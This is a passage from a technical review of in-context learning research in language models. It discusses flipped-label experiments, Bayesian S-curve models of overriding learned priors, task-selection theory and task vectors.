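Kossen and colleagues take this plateau as evidence that training has a permanent effect, and they reject Wei and colleagues' claim that large models override learned associations while small ones ignore swapped labels. The two groups disagree partly because they define an override differently. Wei and colleagues look at which label a model chooses, whereas Kossen and colleagues look at whether it becomes as confident as it is with ordinary labels. A model that always gives the swapped label 70% of the probability has therefore overridden the learned association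 by Wei and colleagues' standard, but may not have done so by Kossen and colleagues' standard.

Some prompts also stated the rule before the demonstrations. One said that negative meant positive and positive meant negative, another told the model to ignore all prior knowledge, and another told it to flip the meaning of all answers. These statements helped most on film reviews with LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B, but only when there were few demonstrations. With many, they made no difference, because dozens of consistent demonstrations already make the swap clear. The more serious problem is that the models still performed worse than they did with ordinary labels.

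### When the labels change partway through

Another experiment mixed ordinary and swapped demonstrations in the same prompt. One version put all the ordinary ones first, another put all the swapped ones first, and a third alternated between them. Each full prompt contained equal numbers of both kinds, so the versions differed mainly in how far each kind was from the query.

The versions led to different predictions on almost all the tasks and models tested. Models favored the mapping that came last, and their predictions began to shift as soon as the mapping changed. Kossen and colleagues treat this as a departure from an ideal learner, which would give all the examples equal weight. That ideal assumes a single rule produced every label. If the rule can change partway through, as it did here, it makes sense to trust recent examples more.

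Still, extra weight on recent examples could produce a plateau. If each demonstration counted 5% less than the one after it (an invented figure), even an endless list would carry only as much weight as 20 demonstrations at full strength, and the 60 nearest the query would supply 95% of it. Adding more would then barely increase the total, because each new demonstration would push the older ones further from the query, reducing their weight by almost as much as it added.

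### Deriving an S-shaped curve

If older demonstrations keep enough of their weight, the evidence can grow without limit, and even a strong learned association should eventually give way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* gives a formula for this case. It starts from the rule for posterior odds, written with logarithms so that the terms add instead of multiplying:

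log-odds of the swapped rule = starting log-odds + evidence from the demonstrations

The starting log-odds, *b*, are negative when training favors the ordinary labels. Log-odds convert to a probability as follows:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The next step is to work out how fast the evidence grows. When every demonstration carries a swapped label, the swapped rule fits all of them and the ordinary rule fits none. If each misfit counts equally against the ordinary rule, the evidence grows in proportion to *N*, the number of demonstrations. Real models seem to get less from each further example, however. Earlier studies had found that the avoidable part of a model's prediction error on the *n*th example shrinks roughly as A/n^α, where A and α are constants. The paper assumes that the evidence per demonstration shrinks in the same way. For α between 0 and 1, adding up these amounts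 gives approximately

A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α)

The full formula is therefore

P(swapped label) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + γN^(1−α))))

The probability follows a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve when plotted against N^(1−α). The evidence keeps growing, but it hardly changes the probability while the log-odds are strongly negative. It changes the probability most when the log-odds are near zero, meaning the two rules are about equally plausible.

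If *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = ½ (values invented for illustration), the log-odds are −6 plus the square root of *N*.

| Demonstrations | Log-odds | Probability of the swapped label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 8 | −3.2 | 4% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |

An experimenter who used only eight demonstrations, as Krishna Kumar did, would conclude that this imaginary model can't override its learned associations. With 32, the number Wei and colleagues used, the probability of the swapped label would be about 42%, and if the learned association were slightly weaker, most answers would be the swapped label.

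The turning point comes when the evidence cancels the starting log-odds, at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). In the example, this is 6², or 36 demonstrations. If the starting log-odds were −12, the turning point would be at 144, just beyond the 140 film reviews that fit into LLaMA-2's prompt. With this value of α, an association twice as strong in log-odds takes four times as many demonstrations to overcome.

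### A real limit or a slow climb

The paper tested its formula on swapped financial-sentiment labels, using up to 128 examples per prompt and averaging results over 100 random prompts for each number of examples. Its main model, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, needed many more examples to adopt these labels than to adopt a persona. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the probabilities measured on data not used to fit it.

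This test is close to one of Kossen and colleagues' experiments, which used the same collection of financial sentences and rotated the same three labels. However, Kossen and colleagues could fit at most 73 demonstrations into LLaMA-2's prompt. The newer model eventually adopted the rotated labels, which is evidence against a limit that applies to all language models.

The high correlation is weaker evidence about the shape of the curve. The experiment also varied the model's internal state by adding a set of numbers that pushed it towards or away from the swapped labels. The held-out data came from pushes of different strengths, not from larger numbers of demonstrations, so the fit doesn't show that a curve based on 64 demonstrations would correctly predict the result at 128. The formula also always rises to 100% with enough demonstrations, so it can't describe a model that levels off at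 70%.

Kossen and colleagues' results don't fit very well with the possibility that they stopped adding demonstrations on the flat part at the start of such a curve. There, a model is still confident in the ordinary labels, so its entropy is low and most of its answers are wrong by the new mapping. Their models had already risen above guessing and were unusually uncertain. On a two-label task, high uncertainty occurs in the steep middle of the curve, where further demonstrations should change the probabilities fastest.

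A very slow climb is more plausible. If the evidence grows as N^0.2, for example, doubling the number of demonstrations increases it by only 15%, which could easily look like a plateau in a noisy curve. In several of the tasks, fewer than 50 demonstrations also fit in the prompt. Alternatively, the plateau may have been real in the older models, perhaps because demonstrations had less influence the further they were from the query.

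A lasting difference between results with ordinary and swapped labels does not prove that there is a ceiling. In the Bayesian account, the learned association adds to the evidence when the labels are ordinary and subtracts from it when they are swapped, so the difference in log-odds never disappears, even when both probabilities are close to 100%. A better test would be to give a model with a larger token limit several hundred short demonstrations, fit the curve to the first hundred, and check whether the log-odds keep rising as predicted.

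### Five contradictions that count as 2.4

*Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test, although it studies numerical predictions instead of labels. It tested five models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with extended reasoning switched off. All five are much newer than the models in the swapped-label experiments.

One task is to predict how far a loaded beam bends, given the width and depth of its cross-section. Depth matters much more than width. A beam that is 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep bends a quarter as far as one that is 200 mm wide and 100 mm deep. In each of the five examples in the basic prompt, the width equals the depth, so the numbers don't reveal which measurement has the greater effect. A model can infer this only from the names "width" and "depth" and what it learned about beams in training.

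Ma and colleagues then replaced some of these examples with ones that swapped the roles of the two measurements, contrary to physics. They scored the predictions from +1, for following the names, to −1, for following the swapped roles. With informative names, the median score fell from 0.89 to −0.24 when all five examples contradicted the names. When neutral descriptions replaced the names, it fell from 0 to −0.86. Without the names, about 2.4 contradicting examples were enough to lower the score to −0.24, so the learned association offset roughly half of the contradicting evidence.

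They summarize this influence as the prior weight:

prior weight = (score with names − score without names) / (1 − score without names)

A prior weight of 0 means the names made no difference, and 1 means the model followed them regardless of the examples. For five contradictions, the figures above give (−0.24 + 0.86) / (1 + 0.86), or about 0.33. The average weight over one to five contradictions was 0.43. The weight varied widely between tasks. In one task about soil strength, predictions followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them.

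The models differed just as much, from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. DeepSeek-V3.2 seems to have had less knowledge to override in this task, so its low value doesn't show that it is exceptionally good at overriding what it knows. When the examples didn't settle whether the roles were exchanged, only 63% of its predictions were closer to the value implied by the names than to the value with the roles exchanged, compared with 91% for Gemini 3 Flash.

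In a larger version with 20 examples, the prior weight declined towards zero as the number of contradictions rose to 20. Ma and colleagues took the results with up to five contradictions and fitted an S-shaped curve in which each contradiction subtracts the same amount from the log-odds. They then used the curve to predict the prior weight at 8, 12, 16 and 20 contradictions. For four of the models, the correlation between prediction and result was between 0.87 and 0.997, but the predictions for DeepSeek-V3.2 were much worse. A high correlation isn't hard to get with only four points per model on a generally falling curve. The comparison still tests whether the curve holds for more contradictions than it was fitted to, and the financial-sentiment experiment has no such test.

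The total number of examples stayed the same, so the share of contradicting examples rose with their number. Comparing five contradicting examples out of five with five out of 20 would help separate the effects of number and share. It may also be reasonable for a model to discount examples that contradict a textbook formula, just as it might treat swapped labels as mistakes.

### Finding distant evidence and acting on it

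A demonstration near the start of a long prompt might have little effect because the model can't find it or finds it but doesn't use it. *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities with English and Chinese expressions that can be taken literally or figuratively. In one English example, the prompt opens with a scene in a warehouse that stores sacks of beans. Up to about 128,000 tokens of neutral filler follow, then a statement that Riley "spilled the beans" and a question about whether Riley revealed a secret or dropped actual beans.

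Each of eight models was asked to interpret the sentence, identify the opening scene, and interpret the sentence again without the scene. The last question shows the model's default reading. If that reading is wrong for the scene, the model has to override it.

In the English cases that required an override, DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the scene 98.9% of the time but chose the right meaning only 80.6% of the time. It therefore often chose the wrong meaning even when it could identify the scene. Asking both questions in the same prompt gave a similar result, with accuracy across all cases of 100% for the scene and 90–92% for the meaning. The expression *cold feet* caused 19 errors across the eight models, more than any other expression. In each one, the model correctly identified a scene that called for the literal meaning but chose the figurative one.

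Three of the eight models (Qwen3.6-Plus, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1) made no errors in English on either question, so not all current models have this weakness.

Distance alone probably isn't the main cause. DeepSeek V4 Pro interpreted 88% of all English cases correctly with the longest filler, compared with an average of 89% across the seven filler lengths, including zero. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 86% right at about 512,000 tokens and 88% at about a million, while still identifying every scene. The filler increases both the prompt's length and the distance to the scene, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

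A small pilot with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B varied the scene's position in a prompt of fixed length. At about 32,000 tokens, the model overrode its default in 90% of the cases that required it when the scene came at the start, and in 70% when it came in the middle or near the end. Kossen and colleagues found the opposite, a preference for recent demonstrations. But the pilot had only 20 items, about half of which required an override, so the difference amounts to roughly two answers. A single scene at the start of a document may also stand out more than one labeled review among many.

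### Demonstrations that say to trust the picture

More demonstrations can also teach a model to rely on the query instead of what it expects. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, using models that process both images and text. Such a model often answers "2" when asked how many legs are visible in an image of a three-legged peacock. The demonstrations pair images of other unusual animals, such as a dog with five legs, and of ordinary animals with the right answers. Other tasks use animals in unusual colors, traffic signs with the wrong shape, and objects in unusual positions.

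With 16 examples in the prompt, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gained 27.2 percentage points in accuracy on images that contradict expectations, and the 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1. On ordinary images, the larger model gained only 2.9 points and the smaller one lost 1.6. If the examples had mainly taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen by similar amounts on both kinds of image, unless the models already did so well on ordinary images that they had little room to improve.

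The two larger models continued to improve when the number of examples rose from 16 to 32. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models gained less, and the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on unusual object directions fell by 11.5 points.

These demonstrations require a simpler change than swapped labels do. The word "three" keeps its usual meaning and the right answer is visible in the image, so the model only has to stop relying on what it learned about peacocks.

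Even so, extra demonstrations helped only when the model already had the visual skill. In a separate test, the models counted 8 to 16 simple shapes, which involve no expectations about animals. Demonstrations had an inconsistent effect, and accuracy for some counts, including 10 and 15, was lower with them than without. The same limit probably applies to letter reversal, where Llama-3-8B scored higher on the reversed query than on the reversed answer. More pairs like *hot → dloc* could make the rule clearer, but they wouldn't help much if the model can't spell *small* backwards.

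## Models trained on known tasks, and the theory of task selection

Testing whether a model prefers tasks from its training requires knowing which tasks the training contained. This is hard for large language models because their training text is enormous and usually secret. Even a complete search of the text might not settle whether it contained a particular task. For example, puzzle books and programming exercises contain tasks similar to finding a word's opposite and spelling it backwards, and it isn't obvious how similar a task must be to count.

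Some researchers train small models from scratch on data they generate themselves, so any task they leave out is certainly new to the model. Because the data contains no antonyms or capital cities, these models can be used to study how a model selects a task, but not how it retrieves facts.

### Functions instead of words

Wang and colleagues trained three models with the design of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Each demonstration was a list of 20 random numbers, followed by a single number that a hidden function computed from the list. The models had to predict this number for a new list. Each model trained on one kind of function:

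linear: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

quadratic: y = w₁x₁² + w₂x₂² + … + w₂₀x₂₀²

ReLU network: a small neural network in which some units replace negative values with zero

The weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) changed from prompt to prompt, so the models had to infer them from each prompt's demonstrations. The model trained on linear functions was therefore used to linear functions with new weights, but a quadratic function was a new kind of function for it.

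With enough demonstrations, each model's error was close to zero on the kind of function it was trained on. On other kinds, its error approached that of a standard fitting program restricted to the kind in its training. The model trained on linear functions therefore handled quadratic data much like a program fitting a straight line to a curve.

The error of the linear and quadratic models also peaked at 20 demonstrations when the function was of a new kind. This is typical of linear fitting. A rule with 20 weights can usually match 20 examples exactly, even if the function is of a different kind, but it often needs extreme weights to do so. With more examples, an exact match is no longer possible and the weights become less extreme.

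The quadratic test is hard for a linear model because the inputs were symmetric around zero. This makes x and x² uncorrelated, so the best linear rule always predicts zero. Training on more linear functions, up to a million different ones, did not improve the models' performance on quadratic functions or ReLU networks.

A fourth model, trained on all three kinds of function, did about as well on four new kinds, including cubic functions, as the best of the three specialised models. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model selects the training task that best fits the prompt. However, the model trained on ReLU networks was the best specialist on all four new kinds, probably because networks can imitate many other functions. A model that treated every unfamiliar function as a ReLU network would therefore have produced the same result without selecting between tasks.

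### New labels for a familiar distinction

Language models can learn to label reviews *foo* and *bar*, which looks like learning a new task. To test where this ability might come from, Wang and colleagues gave small models an invented vocabulary of numbered words. In the simplest task, the label's number was the input's number plus a shift that was fixed within each prompt. There were only five possible inputs, so a model could answer by lookup. Models trained on a wider range of shifts, and so on more labels, did better with labels they had never seen.

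A harder task was more like sorting reviews. A hidden linear function assigned each list of numbers a value, and lists whose values fell in the same band shared a label. The model had to work out which earlier lists were in the same band as the query, then copy their label. Three models were trained on shifts of 100 to 200, 100 to 1,000 and 100 to 2,000. Only the model trained on the widest range could handle shifts of 3,000 to 3,100, where all the labels were new.

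When a quadratic function determined the bands instead, a wider range of training labels didn't help, even though the right label usually appeared in the prompt. The linear models couldn't identify which lists belonged together. The quadratic task may also have been slightly harder because, with the same scaling, its values spread over about 40% more bands within a prompt, which leaves fewer examples of each label to copy.

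These results suggest that a model can attach new labels to a distinction it can already make, but can't necessarily learn a new distinction. Labeling film reviews *foo* or *bar* requires only the first ability.

### A random rule for Llama-3-8B

Wang and colleagues then looked for the same limit in Llama-3-8B. They drew 1,000 tokens at random from its vocabulary and took the embedding of each, a list of 4,096 numbers. A random formula assigned each token to one of ten classes based on the first 30 of these numbers, and ten other tokens served as the class labels. After seeing labeled tokens, the model classified new ones with accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing.

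In a lookup version, the prompt repeated the same ten tokens and their labels 20 times, and the model did much better. Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that real language models may also fail to learn new mappings from a prompt.

But the classification task is a poor substitute for an unfamiliar relation between words. A single position in an embedding generally has no meaning a person could name, and a random combination of 30 positions is unlikely to match any distinction people make, so *cat* and *kitten* could easily fall into different classes. The formula also has 300 weights, and the prompt gives no hint that the other 4,066 positions are irrelevant, so a linguist who saw it could only guess.

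To check that the task wasn't simply too hard, the researchers trained a GPT-2 model on a version of it, and that model succeeded. But its embeddings had only 20 numbers, compared with 4,096 in Llama-3-8B, so it had far less to ignore. Llama-3-8B's failure shows that it can't learn an arbitrary formula over its own embeddings from a prompt, but is little evidence of whether it could learn a new rule about meanings, such as "give the animal that eats this one".

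Models did learn who had written private Slack messages, though they can't have learned this in training. Wang and colleagues reply that the training text may have included other authorship problems, and that they deny only that models can learn new kinds of mapping. They may be right, but this makes their claim hard to test on a large language model, because a similar task somewhere in the training text could explain any success.

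Their last experiment with language models had a more positive result. The prompt contained sentences that a model could sort by sentiment, subject or continent, each labeled RqF, IwZ or SdK, which are nonsense strings. A sentence about a new basketball league in Kenya gets IwZ if the criterion is subject (sports) and SdK if it is continent (Africa). As the number of demonstrations grew, the model's answers matched the criterion used for the labels significantly better than the other two.

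The scoring was lenient, counting an answer as correct if each of its tokens was among the model's five most probable. With only three labels, a model that gave all of them high probability could score well on every criterion. The difference in accuracy between criteria is therefore more informative than the accuracy on any one of them. It suggests that the model can select among familiar ways of sorting text when only the demonstrations indicate which to use.

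### Why a task with no prior weight can't win

The usual theory of this choice comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. It treats the model's prediction as an average over the tasks in its training:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(task | prompt) × P(answer | task, prompt)

The weights P(task | prompt) follow the rule for posterior odds, which multiplies a task's prior weight by the evidence. A task with a prior weight of zero therefore stays at zero whatever the prompt contains. Xie and colleagues exclude this case from their proof by assuming that the prompt's task is one of the training tasks, but they also tested it in an experiment. They trained a small transformer on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five "concepts", each with its own rules for which tokens tend to follow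 which. The model could continue prompts based on any of the five, and improved with more demonstrations, but it failed on prompts based on five new concepts.

The same argument applies to *hot → dloc*. Suppose the task "find the opposite and spell it backwards" has a prior weight of one in a trillion, and the alternative is a rule that produces random letters. A random four-letter string has a 1 in 456,976 chance of being *dloc*. If the correct task produces *dloc* half the time, each four-letter demonstration multiplies the odds of that task by about 228,000. After three such demonstrations, the odds are about 12,000 to 1 in its favour.

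So if a model that weighed tasks this way kept reversing the query after many demonstrations, either the composite task had a prior weight of practically zero, or the model selected the right task but could not carry it out.

A zero prior would also help explain why the model reverses the query even though reversal fits none of the demonstrations. If the correct task isn't available, the weights go to whichever familiar task comes closest to fitting. *Dloc* isn't the reverse of *hot*, but it looks more like a failed attempt at reversal than at naming an opposite. If, for illustration, it were 100 times as probable under reversal as under naming opposites, three such demonstrations would multiply the odds in favour of reversal by a million.

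Still, inability seems the more likely explanation. The small Llama model that translated the opposites of English words into Spanish had probably seen few examples of that combination either, yet it often succeeded, so a model may be able to assemble a task from familiar parts. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest that a model might handle unseen concepts by combining meanings with general operations such as copying or reordering. If finding an opposite had a weight of 1 in 1,000 and reversing letters 1 in 10,000, and a model could combine them freely, the combined task would start with a weight of 1 in 10 million. Two demonstrations like *hot → dloc* would be enough to overcome that low weight.

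The theory assumes that the model reproduces the training distribution exactly, so it can't represent a model that infers the task but can't perform it. In the formula for the average, P(answer | task, prompt) is always what the task requires. A real model could put nearly all its weight on the right task and still get this factor wrong. An experimenter could test for this by offering *llams*, *gib* and *egral* (*small*, *big* and *large* reversed) as options after the demonstrations. A model that picks *llams* but can't write it has probably inferred the task.

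### GPT-4 learns altered addition

In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) tested a case in which a model can both select an unusual task and carry it out. They gave GPT-4 arithmetic examples whose answers followed an altered form of addition.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary sum | Altered sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
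| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

The first two demonstrations made GPT-4 more likely to give the ordinary sum, although both contradicted it. They apparently showed that the task was some kind of addition, and GPT-4 used the familiar kind. With eight demonstrations, it gave the altered sum in about three-quarters of cases. Lin and Lee call the early stage "task retrieval" and the later stage "task learning". They say that a model can learn an uncommon skill from enough examples if the skill's prior probability isn't zero.

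Letter reversal also requires the model to compute a familiar answer and then change it. If Llama-3-8B could do both steps, its accuracy on the reversed opposite should overtake its accuracy on the reversed query after a few demonstrations, as accuracy on the altered sum did in GPT-4. Changing the sum was presumably much easier than spelling a word backwards.

### When a missing task isn't impossible

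A trained model can give some weight to a task that was missing from its training data. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on linear functions with ten coefficients. They treated each function's coefficients as a direction in ten-dimensional space and allowed only directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. The best an ideal Bayesian learner with this training can do on an excluded direction is use the nearest permitted one.

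When the limit was well below 120°, the transformers did well only on directions inside it. When it was about 120° or higher, they did equally well on all directions, including those more than 175° from the fixed one, which were at least 55° from any training direction. They therefore beat the ideal Bayesian learner on functions with no prior probability in the training data.

However, the gap in the training was small, because in ten dimensions about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of a fixed one. The functions were also all linear, so the result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that training on a million linear functions didn't help with quadratic ones. Varied training seems to let a model fill in gaps within a family of tasks, but that doesn't mean it can handle a different family.

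In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that keeps the Bayesian approach. They trained transformers on three problems: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression, and classification. The transformers' predictions fell between those of two Bayesian learners. The first gives weight only to the exact tasks in the training data, and the second to every task that the process behind those tasks could have generated. Models trained on more varied tasks were closer to the second learner. With a moderate number of tasks, longer training moved them back towards the first.

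The relevant prior is therefore the one the trained model effectively uses, which also depends on how varied and how long its training was. Even a full list of Llama-3-8B's training tasks wouldn't show whether the model gives *hot → dloc* any weight. Its training was far more varied than that of any model in these experiments, which is another reason to doubt that the weight is zero.

### The theorem on low error

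Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about which training task a model favours when the prompt's task is new. It uses a model of training data from Lin and Lee, in which tasks come in groups. To generate a training prompt:

1. Choose a group, with a fixed probability for each.
2. Draw the weights of a linear function near the group's typical weights, and a centre for the inputs near the group's typical centre.
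3. Draw inputs around that centre, and compute each answer from the function plus some random noise.

For an ideal learner trained on such data, Lin and Lee derive the exact prediction. The demonstrations change it in two ways. They shift probability between groups, and they adjust the typical weights within each group to fit the examples. For any two groups A and B,

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp(input term + answer term)

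The input term favours the group whose usual inputs are closer to those in the prompt. This can mislead a model. Lin and Lee showed GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by the same question about a banana. GPT-3.5 answered in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating the second question. The inputs looked like questions to answer, and one demonstration wasn't enough to outweigh that.

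Wang and colleagues prove that if A's typical function has a lower average squared error on the demonstrations than B's, the answer term is zero or positive, so the answers never lower A's odds. If A's inputs are also closer to those in the prompt, A's odds don't fall once there are enough demonstrations.

The proof depends on conditions that the paper calls mild, but one of them is impossible. For each input x, written as a column of numbers, it requires the matrix xxᵀ to have no eigenvalue below 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector that keeps its direction (or reverses it). For x = (3, 4), the matrix is

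| | |
|---|---|
| 9 | 12 |
| 12 | 16 |

For x = (3, 4), the matrix xxᵀ stretches (3, 4) by a factor of 25 and turns (4, −3) into (0, 0), so its eigenvalues are 25 and 0. Any input with two or more numbers also gives a zero eigenvalue, because xxᵀ turns every vector at right angles to x into zero. As written, the theorem applies only when each input is a single number, but the accompanying simulations use inputs of three numbers.

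The conclusion survives, because another of the paper's conditions is enough by itself. It requires the average of xxᵀ over the demonstrations to be the identity matrix, meaning that the inputs vary equally in all directions. The answer term then simplifies to

answer term = (E_B − E_A) / (2(σ_y² + Tσ_w²))

E_A and E_B are the total squared errors of the two typical functions, T is the number of demonstrations, σ_y² is the variance of the noise in the answers, and σ_w² is the variance of the weights within a group. The term is positive whenever A has the lower error, as in the theorem.

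The remaining condition is still restrictive because, with two or more numbers per input, it can't hold in a long prompt unless the inputs are centred on zero. That requirement excludes most cases where the input term matters. If all the functions in a group are identical (σ_w² = 0), the result holds for any inputs without the condition.

The formula also shows that this evidence can level off. Suppose A's average squared error is 2 and B's is 4, with σ_y² = 1 and σ_w² = 0.25. One demonstration multiplies the odds of A by about 2.2 and ten multiply them by about 17, but the factor never exceeds 55, however many demonstrations are given. With many demonstrations, the learner adjusts the weights within each group to fit the examples, so the choice of group hardly matters.

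In simulations with four groups, functions with lower errors on the prompt received more weight when the inputs were the same, and groups with closer inputs received more weight when the errors were about equal. The functions in the prompts came from a ReLU network, so they did not belong to any of the groups.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to letter reversal, because it is about linear functions and squared error, and there is no obvious way to measure the squared error between *toh* and *dloc*. It also describes an ideal learner that can compute every task perfectly.

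### How fast demonstrations identify a familiar task

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, extend the Bayesian theory to tasks that a model can reach only in several steps. They begin with a single familiar task. With N demonstrations, and N large enough,

difference from the correct probabilities ≤ βe^(−αN) + ε

The first part shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. Its rate, α, depends on how well the demonstrations separate the right task from its closest competitor. For example, *Japan → Tokyo* and *France → Paris* fit both "give the capital" and "give the largest city", so they don't show whether the answer for the United States should be Washington or New York. *Australia → Sydney* rules out "give the capital". The other part, ε, is the difference between the real model and an ideal Bayesian one, and more demonstrations don't necessarily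 reduce it.

Tong and colleagues tested the role of α by asking two Qwen3 models to name the sport associated with a country. Some examples used distinctive national sports, and others used sports that fitted several possible rules. The larger model (235 billion parameters) got 60.2% of the answers right after eight distinctive examples and 20.2% after eight ambiguous ones. Going from two to eight ambiguous examples didn't help.

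Hardly any rule except the intended one would produce a demonstration like *hot → dloc*, so the theory predicts that a model with any prior weight on the task should identify it quickly. Errors that persist would have to come from ε, which would reflect any inability to spell backwards.

Real models, however, can need many more demonstrations than an ideal learner to identify a task. Tong and colleagues trained small transformers to tell whether demonstrations showed addition, subtraction or multiplication modulo 17, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 16. When every demonstration distinguished the three operations, an ideal learner put 4.1% of its probability on the wrong operations after one demonstration and 0.7% after two. The transformers' average error was 50% after one and still 6.3% after eight. The calculation that three demonstrations should be enough to identify the *hot → dloc*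 task is therefore too optimistic for a real model, though failure after dozens of demonstrations is harder to explain.

They also gave a familiar symbol a new meaning, which is close to an override. In their prompts for the larger Qwen3 model, × stood between two numbers but the answer was their sum. As the number of consistent examples grew, up to 50, the model became more confident in the correct sum and its predictions became steadier. When the symbol varied at random between ×, / and −, the predictions stayed erratic. The experiment used only one fixed query, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

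### Reaching a new task by familiar steps

For a task with zero prior weight, Tong and colleagues accept that no number of demonstrations will make the ideal learner select it. They point out that a model may not need to. If a plan breaks the new task into familiar steps, the model can identify and carry out each one separately, and the error in the final answer is at most the sum of the errors in the steps:

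total error ≤ sum over steps of (βₖe^(−αₖN) + εₖ)

Three steps with errors of 5% each would give a total error of at most 15%. A step with an error of 90% could ruin the result even if the others were accurate.

They tested this with small transformers and the same 17-hour clock. They trained the models on only three operations: x + 1, 2x and x − 3. Applying these in order gives 2(x + 1) − 3 = 2x − 1, which the models never saw as a task. One group of prompts asked for 2x − 1 directly. Another led the models through the three familiar steps. The last group used three steps that also give 2x − 1, but the first two, x + 2 and 2x − 2, were new to the models.

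| Demonstrations | Error, direct | Error, familiar steps | Error, unfamiliar steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 45.6% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 7.2% | 87.7% |
| 16 | 96.3% | 1.6% | 90.4% |
| 64 | 96.5% | 0.8% | 89.8% |

The plan with unfamiliar steps is a useful control. It shows that writing intermediate results doesn't help by itself, at least in these models.

The direct error is slightly above the 94.1% expected by chance. The three trained operations almost never agree with 2x − 1: two of them each match it on one of the 17 numbers, and 2x never does. A model that picked one of the three at random would be wrong 96.1% of the time, very close to the measured figures. This is the result expected under the zero-prior argument for a learner that can choose only among familiar tasks.

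But the setup made that outcome likely. A model trained on just three operations can succeed without learning anything more general, and Goddard et al. and Wurgaft et al. both found that models generalise more when their training tasks are more varied. A large language model might well learn 2x − 1 directly from examples.

Tong and colleagues ran a similar test with a language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on the addition of seven-digit numbers. Compared with answering directly, following a plan that used operations the model had practised, including six-digit addition, improved its accuracy substantially, while following a plan with unpractised operations reduced it. This comparison is less well controlled, because the model received 10,000 extra training examples for each operation in the successful plan and none for those in the other.

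In letter reversal, the corresponding plan is *big → small → llams*. The bound on the total error suggests that this plan would help only if the model can reliably do the step *small → llams*, and some small models can't do it at all. The theory also assumes that the plan is given. A model that sees only pairs such as *hot → dloc* has to discover the missing word, *cold*, by itself, and Tong and colleagues don't explain how it would do that.

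## Evidence from inside the model

When a model answers *gib* instead of *llams*, we can't tell from its output whether it ever found the word *small*. Similarly, a model that calls a good review "negative" may or may not have classified it as positive first. Examining the numbers inside the network can help settle such questions.

Researchers mostly use three methods. Activation patching, which Wang used on redefined words, copies internal values from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. Ablation switches off part of the network, often by setting its output to zero, to test whether the model's output depends on that part. The logit lens turns the values at a middle layer into word probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. It can show that an answer is readable at some layer, but not that later layers use it.

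Many of the results concern attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 of them.

### A task without its demonstrations

Researchers can separate task inference from recall by removing the demonstrations once the model has read them. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, illustrate their method with the demonstrations *Apple → Red* and *Lime → Green*, followed by a dummy query, *Plum →*. They save the numbers the model computes at the last arrow in a layer partway through the network, and call them a task vector. When they run a new prompt containing only *Corn →* and replace the numbers at its arrow in the same layer with the task vector, the model answers *Yellow*.

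The first prompt didn't mention corn, so the vector can't contain its color, which must come from the weights. The second prompt had no demonstrations, so the vector must supply the task.

The table shows accuracy on the three kinds of task in the letter-reversal experiment, with ordinary answers. GPT-J is an open model with 6 billion parameters.

| Model | Task | Query alone | With task vector | With demonstrations |
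|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Capitals | 19% | 72% | 80% |
| GPT-J | Antonyms | 43% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-J | English to French | 14% | 34% | 54% |
| LLaMA 13B | Capitals | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| LLaMA 13B | Antonyms | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| LLaMA 13B | English to French | 15% | 70% | 84% |

For capitals in GPT-J, the vector provided 87% of the improvement from demonstrations (53 of 61 percentage points), but only half for French translations.

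In another test, Hendel and colleagues gave models demonstrations of one task and inserted the vector of a conflicting one. When the correct answer in the demonstrations was the last letter in a list and the vector came from prompts where it was the first, the model gave the first letter 78% of the time. Both tasks have letters as answers, so the vector must have carried the rule as well as the kind of answer. This makes it less likely that vectors generally carry only the kind of answer, although a vector that merely meant "answer with a city" might still do well on capitals, because *Germany* already suggests *Berlin*.

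All these tasks had single-token answers, which seriously limits what they can show about letter reversal. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that a task vector carries only what the model needs for its next token. Applied to *big*, a vector from prompts such as *hot → dloc* might therefore produce the start of *llams* but not the rest. The vector would still be worth extracting, because an answer of *gib* would mean that the model had picked up the backwards spelling but not the switch to the opposite word.

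### Adding a function vector

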